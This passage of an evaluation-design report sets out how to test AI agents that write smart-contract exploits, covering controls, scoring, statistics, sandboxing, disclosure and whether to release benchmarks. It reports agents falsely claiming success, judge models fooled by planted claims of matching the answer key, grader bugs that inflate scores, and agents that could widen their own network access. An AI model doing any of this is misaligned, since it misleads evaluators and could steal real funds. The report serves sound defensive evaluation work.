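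The team tries out its instructions and tools on ten older thefts, then makes no further changes to the instructions or tools. If it kept adjusting them on the test contracts, the score would partly reflect what the team had learned about those contracts. The International Network recommends recording each adjustment, the reason for it and its effect. It also recommends always scoring every model the same way, but says identical prompts can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may lead to an underestimate of another's ability.

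For the test itself, the team uses 40 thefts that took place after the model's release, in a closed environment that provides no data from after the chosen block. The team includes every theft from a set period that meets written criteria, instead of picking interesting ones, because A1's results suggest that the choice of thefts can strongly affect the score.

Someone on the team also has to write a working attack for each contract and run it in the harness to confirm that the task is possible. OpenZeppelin asks for this too, after finding flaws in EVMbench that nobody could exploit. Writing and testing these attacks is probably the most expensive part of the evaluation. Five runs on each theft, five more on each by a version without tools, and one on each of 80 control contracts would make 480 runs. At o3-pro's average cost in A1, they would cost about $1,700, much less than the experts'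 time would.

### Controls

To check which flaw a profitable attack used, the team writes a repaired version of each contract and replays the attack on it, much as Andersson and colleagues did in *PoCo*. *BountyBench*, a set of 40 flaws in ordinary software, accepts an exploit only if it works on the current version and fails on the patched one. Zhang, Ji and colleagues wrote a patch when none existed. The repaired contract has to stop the known attack and still do what it is supposed to do. If an agent's attack still makes money after the repair, the agent may have found a second flaw or a fault in the harness, so a person should inspect the attack.

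The repaired contracts are also useful as tasks. Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, tested 15 models on pairs of nearly identical contracts in which only one contract had a flaw. The models relied heavily on names and comments, which led to many false alarms. If an agent reports the same flaw in both versions, it probably hasn't understood the code, even though its report on the flawed version is correct.

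The other 40 control contracts were deployed recently and have no known flaw. They show how much the agent spends when there is probably nothing to find, and how often it falsely claims success. Peng and colleagues point out that current benchmarks, including their own, do not penalize false alarms. These contracts also test the profit check, but only roughly, because even if none of the 40 produces a false profit, the true rate of false profits could be as high as 9 percent. An unexpected profit could also come from a real flaw, since nobody can be sure the contracts are sound.

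The team should then test some agents that ought to fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service test, and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. The tasks it passed involved impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that didn't allow changes, and the test counted leaving the booking alone as a success. In a smart contract test, an agent that submits an empty attack, or only trades its starting funds back and forth, should score zero.

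Zhu and colleagues found a different kind of error in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. For one type of attack, the scoring code looked for a certain command in a log but didn't check whether the command had run. This error raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. They found another error because agents passed one kind of task every time, which looked suspicious.

In the version without tools, the same model receives the source code and writes one attack in a single response. The harness runs the attack but gives the model no feedback. The gap between this score and the main one measures how much the tools and feedback contribute. A high score without tools would be a reason to check for memorised answers, since the model could not look up balances or test its code.

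### A conventional fuzzer

The team should also run a fuzzer, since an expensive agent may find little that cheaper software would miss. A1's comparison with ItyFuzz shows both the value of this control and how hard it is to do well. ItyFuzz's ten successes on the VERITE incidents were not simply a subset of A1's 17. Gervais and Zhou published the results for each incident, which give these counts:

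| | ItyFuzz succeeded | ItyFuzz failed |
|---|---|---|
| **A1 succeeded** | 7 | 10 |
| **A1 failed** | 3 | 7 |

If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would occur about 9 percent of the time, so the result favors A1 but isn't conclusive. A1 also had the advantage of combining 12 runs from six models. Single runs of o3-pro solved an average of 13 of the 27, only three more than ItyFuzz.

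Gervais and Zhou took ItyFuzz's results from the VERITE study instead of running it themselves, so A1 and ItyFuzz may have had different time limits and starting funds. The set also contains only thefts that VERITE's own fuzzer could reproduce, which may favor fuzzers in general. However, A1's lead grows to 13 against seven if an attack must make at least $100 to count, and ItyFuzz raised false alarms on five of the incidents it did not solve.

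ItyFuzz solved three incidents that the agent did not, which is a good reason to use both. Together, they solved 20 of the 27, and Gervais and Zhou suggest combining them in future tools. In the sample evaluation, the team itself runs the fuzzer, with the same forks, starting funds and profit check as the agent. It also repeats the fuzzer's runs, since the fuzzer's random choices affect its results too. Equal spending is a fairer limit than equal time, because the average o3-pro run costs as much as many hours on an ordinary rented computer.

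### Success, stages and human review

The team writes down what counts as success before the first test run. A run succeeds if the harness can replay its attack on a fresh fork and the attacker gains at least 0.1 ether, or the equivalent on another chain, after replacing every other token it spent. The agent must also have used none of the simulator's special powers. An attack that exploits a real flaw other than the expected one still counts, but the team reports it separately.

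Fixing the scoring rule in advance matters because reasonable rules can give quite different scores, depending, for example, on whether they count A1's attacks that earned almost nothing as successes. If the team later finds that its rule was a mistake, it can change the rule, but it should then publish the results under both versions.

Besides checking for profit, the team records how far each run got, from understanding the contract to judging whether to continue. Suppose two agents each succeed in a quarter of their runs. One usually fails because it reads the wrong contract, while the other usually has a sound plan but runs out of time. The second agent might do much better with more time, but the team couldn't tell that from the success rate alone.

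These stages should not earn points toward the main score, since agents can collect points without getting any closer to an attack. Even partial credit for money can change a ranking. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.8 percent with partial credit and fully solved five of 16 tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort scored 41.4 percent but fully solved seven. Readers therefore need both the partial-credit score and the number of tasks fully solved.

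A language model could assign the stages, but the International Network says evaluators should check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. One risk is that the model acting as judge accepts the agent's claims about its own work. Peng and colleagues tested this by adding to each of 120 wrong reports a statement that the report matched the answer key. GPT-5 accepted four of the reports, and two newer judges accepted one each.

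People should review every success, because a small sample can miss cheating. If agents cheated in four of the 200 main runs, a random sample of 20 would miss all four about 65 percent of the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also warns that spot checks may miss rare behavior, and recommends searching the logs for it with AI tools. The team can run such tools on all 200 logs and have people read whatever the tools flag.

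Failures need review too, because the harness may have caused some. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 logs that found refusals and problems with tools. In OSWorld, a test of agents that use computers, Zhu and colleagues found that changes to outside websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks. This lowered a leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. In the sample evaluation, people read a random selection of the failures and at least one log from every contract the agent never solved.

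### How much a small test can show

Park and Gleason's agent carried out two of 20 price-manipulation thefts without guidance and 14 of 20 with it. A 95 percent confidence interval around each of these rates gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate on similar thefts. If researchers repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

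The simplest formula works poorly here. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, but 20 results are not many. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval is more reliable. For a success rate p in n independent tasks, its limits are:

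(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95 percent confidence, z is 1.96. The two formulas give:

| Result | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 (10%) | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| 14 of 20 (70%) | 49.9% to 90.1% | 48.1% to 85.5% |

The simple formula is clearly wrong for the lower result because its interval includes negative success rates, which are impossible. The Wilson intervals don't overlap, but they are wide, and they account only for chance, not for the advantage of guidance based on the same 20 thefts.

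In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. If two models attempted the same contracts, there can be statistical reason to think one is better even when their intervals overlap, so ISED is too cautious in saying that overlap may mean there is none. Suppose that in one run each, model A solves 20 of 40 contracts and model B solves the same 20 plus eight more. Their intervals overlap, at 35 to 65 percent and 55 to 82 percent. But if the models were equally good, all eight differences would favor the same model less than 1 percent of the time.

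Counting repeated runs of the same task as independent tasks can make confidence intervals too narrow. Gervais and Zhou ran each model twice on 36 incidents and calculated Wilson intervals as if the 72 runs were independent tasks. For o3-pro, which succeeded in 54.2 percent of runs, the interval was 43 to 65 percent. However, o3-pro usually got the same result both times, so the second run added much less information than a new incident would have.

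One solution is to resample whole incidents. The researcher draws 36 incidents at random, returning each one to the pool before drawing the next, so some come up several times and others not at all. Each draw includes both results for that incident. The researcher calculates the success rate for the sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the rates.

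For o3-pro, this gives an interval of about 40 to 69 percent. The 72 runs were therefore about as informative as 45 independent ones. The same method gives an interval for the difference between two models if each card has both models' results.

Resampling still can't make up for a small number of incidents, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it also performs poorly on small samples. It fails completely when every result is the same. In the retest by Peng and colleagues, all 110 attempts on 22 thefts failed, so resampling would always give a success rate of zero. The upper limit of a Wilson interval is 3.4 percent if the attempts are treated as independent, but 15 percent if each theft counts as one result. The higher limit is safer, because five agents failing on the same theft is much weaker evidence than failures on five different thefts.

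A more elaborate approach estimates the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each model. NIST, the US standards agency, tried this with 22 models on three benchmarks and reported that the approach measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

These calculations also help with choosing the number of runs. If the new contracts vary as much as A1's did for o3-pro, the margins of error would be roughly:

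| Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 36 incidents, two runs each | ±15 percentage points |
| 36 incidents, unlimited runs | ±13 points |
| 72 incidents, one run each | ±12 points |
| 40 incidents, five runs each | ±13 points |

Adding new incidents therefore improves the estimate of the average success rate more than repeating runs on old ones. But recent, reproducible thefts are scarce, and repeated runs also show which contracts the agent exploits only sometimes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who tested 14 models, describes using five runs per task and recommends reporting how much the results varied on each task. It also advises against presenting a single run as proof of reliable ability.

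### What the report should contain

A second team should be able to repeat the evaluation without asking the first team for missing details. The report therefore needs:

- **The plan:** the question, the success rule, and every later change with its date and reason.
- **The model:** its dated identifier, such as o3-pro-2025-06-10, along with the provider and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort.
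- **The harness:** its version, tools, instructions, starting funds and internet access.
- **The budgets:** the limits on time, tokens and executions, and the number of runs per contract.
- **The tasks:** the blockchain, block number, contract addresses and compiler version for each, with a saved copy of any outside data.
- **Every run:** its result and the stage it reached, including refusals, crashes and timeouts.
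- **The evidence:** full logs and submitted attacks, and the method for reviewing them.
- **The costs:** the amounts spent on successful and failed runs, and the hours that people worked.
- **The uncertainty:** the confidence intervals and how the team calculated them.
- **Conflicts of interest:** any ties to the model's developer or to a company that sells audits.

How researchers count missing runs can change which model ranks first. On the 22 new thefts, Peng and colleagues reported detection scores of 65.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 59.1 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort. Both models found 13 flaws, but the harness failed to grade two of Claude's attempts, and the researchers left those out. If they had counted those attempts as failures, the models would have tied. But on EVMbench's older flaws, they divided each model's count by all 120, even when some tasks had timed out.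 Readers can see these choices only because the study gives the raw counts.

### Testing safely and reporting new flaws

Evaluators should run every attack in a simulator that can't send transactions to a live blockchain, and give the agent no keys to accounts that hold real money. Read-only access to a live chain is also a risk if the agent can turn it into wider internet access, so it is safer to copy the necessary state first and then run the simulator offline. The scoring code should run on a separate machine that the agent can't reach.

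The evaluation needs a disclosure plan for the 40 contracts with no known flaw, because the agent may find a real flaw in one of them. In ordinary software, researchers usually tell the developer privately and wait for a fix. This often doesn't work for smart contracts, since the developer may be anonymous and unable to change the code. A public warning could also help thieves find the flaw.

Xiao and colleagues had trouble reaching the developers about both of the new flaws their agents found. For one, they tried contact details in the source code but got no reply. They were working with SEAL, a security group, on a rescue when a stranger saved the money. For the other, which a thief later exploited, they found no way to contact the developer.

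Before testing, the team should agree who will confirm any new flaw the agent finds, whom to contact and how quickly, and which outside group can help if the contract's developer doesn't answer. The agent's logs should stay private until the money is safe. Rescuing funds means moving other people's money on a live chain, so the team should leave that to people with the necessary experience and legal advice.

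### Releasing a benchmark that could help attackers

The report's requirements conflict with safety when publishing an evaluation's logs and tools could help someone steal. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this risk but decided to release SCONE-bench. They argue that attackers already have strong financial reasons to build such tools, so a public release mainly helps defenders, who can test contracts and fix flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI also released EVMbench's tasks and tools, and it applies its safeguards mostly to its models, through safety training, monitoring and wider access for trusted users.

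The argument for release is strongest for attacks that reproduce old thefts. Working attacks for the thefts in SCONE-bench were already public, and the money was gone. The argument is weaker for a complete harness, which can be run on new contracts as easily as old ones. Some attackers would build their own, but a released harness would save them time, and others may lack the skill to build one. Defenders also benefit only if they scan a contract before a thief does, and many contracts have no one looking after them.

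ISED argues that evaluators cannot safely publish some cybersecurity data and should instead describe how they made and checked it, perhaps with artificial examples. They could share more with governments and other trusted groups. ISED also recommends keeping a large part of a test private so that it doesn't enter later models' training data.

But withholding test data makes errors harder to find. OpenZeppelin published its objections to four of the contract flaws listed in EVMbench 12 days after the benchmark's release, and Peng and colleagues had already begun their retest. Neither could have done this with only a general description of the data. If a private test has a wrong answer key, the mistake may remain for years, and outsiders have to trust the organization that holds the test.

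An independent organization could hold the private tasks and run other people's models on them. This would allow new measurements on the same tasks, but outside experts would still need access to check the tasks. NIST has started a program like this, in which developers don't see the test data in advance, though PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that it will begin with models that process images and text.

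The team running the sample evaluation can publish the old incidents, scoring code, repaired contracts and results of every run. It gives the full logs and the most effective instructions only to vetted researchers, because instructions can help an attacker as much as Park and Gleason's guidance helped their agent. The team also publishes a cryptographic hash of the withheld files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Readers can then check that the files are the originals if they become public later.
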